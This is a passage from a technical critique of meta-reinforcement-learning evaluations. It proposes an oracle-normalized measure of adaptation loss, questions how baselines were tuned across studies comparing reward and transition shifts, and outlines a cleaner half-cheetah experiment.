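Percentage losses are no better, because returns have different lower limits. A sparse reward cannot fall below 0, and a success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a half-cheetah's score can be negative. Suppose that score falls from −50 to −100 over 200 steps, which doubles the penalty. If the designer had added 1 to every reward, the same behaviour would have scored 150 and then 100, a loss of one third.

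One measure avoids these problems by comparing an agent's loss with the loss from acting perfectly for the best-suited training task. If $M'$ is the test task and $\pi^*_A$ the best policy for training task $A$, the measure is

$$\frac{J_{M'}(\text{oracle})-J_{M'}(\text{frozen agent})}{J_{M'}(\text{oracle})-\max_A J_{M'}(\pi^*_A)}.$$

A value of 0 means that the agent did as well as the oracle, 1 means that it did as well as the best familiar policy, and a value above 1 means that it did worse than that policy. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant return to every episode doesn't affect the value, because the change cancels. If some familiar policy is as good as the oracle, the denominator is 0 and the task can't test adaptation.

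The offline tests by Qian and colleagues give a rough idea of the results, if their agent's score on familiar tasks is used in place of the missing oracle. Their half-cheetah lost 54 points on new speeds, and running at the nearest familiar speed would have lost 50, so the measure is about 1.1. Their ant lost 210 points on new directions, and moving in the nearest familiar direction would have lost about 27, so the measure is about 8. Both are reward shifts, and with so much variation within one kind, an average over a few settings of each kind can't establish a difference between the two.

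The reward and transition tests should also match in whether they interpolate or extrapolate. Kim and colleagues' mass tests all interpolate, but the setting they single out as difficult for the baselines, the ant with two training directions, includes extrapolation. Worse results in that setting than in the walker's mass tests could therefore be due entirely to extrapolation rather than to rewards being harder.

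A separate problem is that rival researchers ran most of the baselines in all three studies. MIER was the strongest method in Mendonca and colleagues' tests but reached success rates of only 0.45 to 0.65 in Kim and colleagues' tests. The tasks were different, so this gap alone proves nothing. But Kim and colleagues ran the baselines with default settings, and they chose TAVT's values for blending latents and mixing next states partly by its performance on the out-of-distribution tasks. Mendonca and colleagues did tune PEARL, trying several values for two of its settings.

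Baselines with the same name can differ. Benad and colleagues compared the original PEARL with their prediction-trained version and also tuned the weight of its KL penalty before using it as a baseline. A weak baseline makes a new method look good, but it distorts a comparison between reward and transition shifts only if it is weaker on one than on the other. That could easily happen, since default settings often come from the standard benchmarks, where most tasks differ in their rewards.

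A cleaner experiment would train one agent on tasks that vary in both rewards and transitions. For example, a half-cheetah could have to hold a target speed, with the target and the strength of its motors both varying from task to task within a training range. Researchers would then test the same network in four conditions: both quantities inside their ranges, only the speed outside, only the motor strength outside, and both outside. They would choose the new speeds and strengths so that the best familiar policy lost the same amount under either shift. The robot, simulator, form of the reward and number of training tasks would stay the same throughout.

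An oracle trained on the wider ranges would show how much of each loss was avoidable. A second agent, trained only on the narrow ranges but given the true speed and motor strength as inputs, would help separate errors in the task estimate from errors in the policy. If the ordinary agent lost more than this informed agent when the speed was new, but not when the motor strength was new, the asymmetry would come from the context encoder. If both agents lost more on new speeds than on new motor strengths, it would come mainly from the policy.
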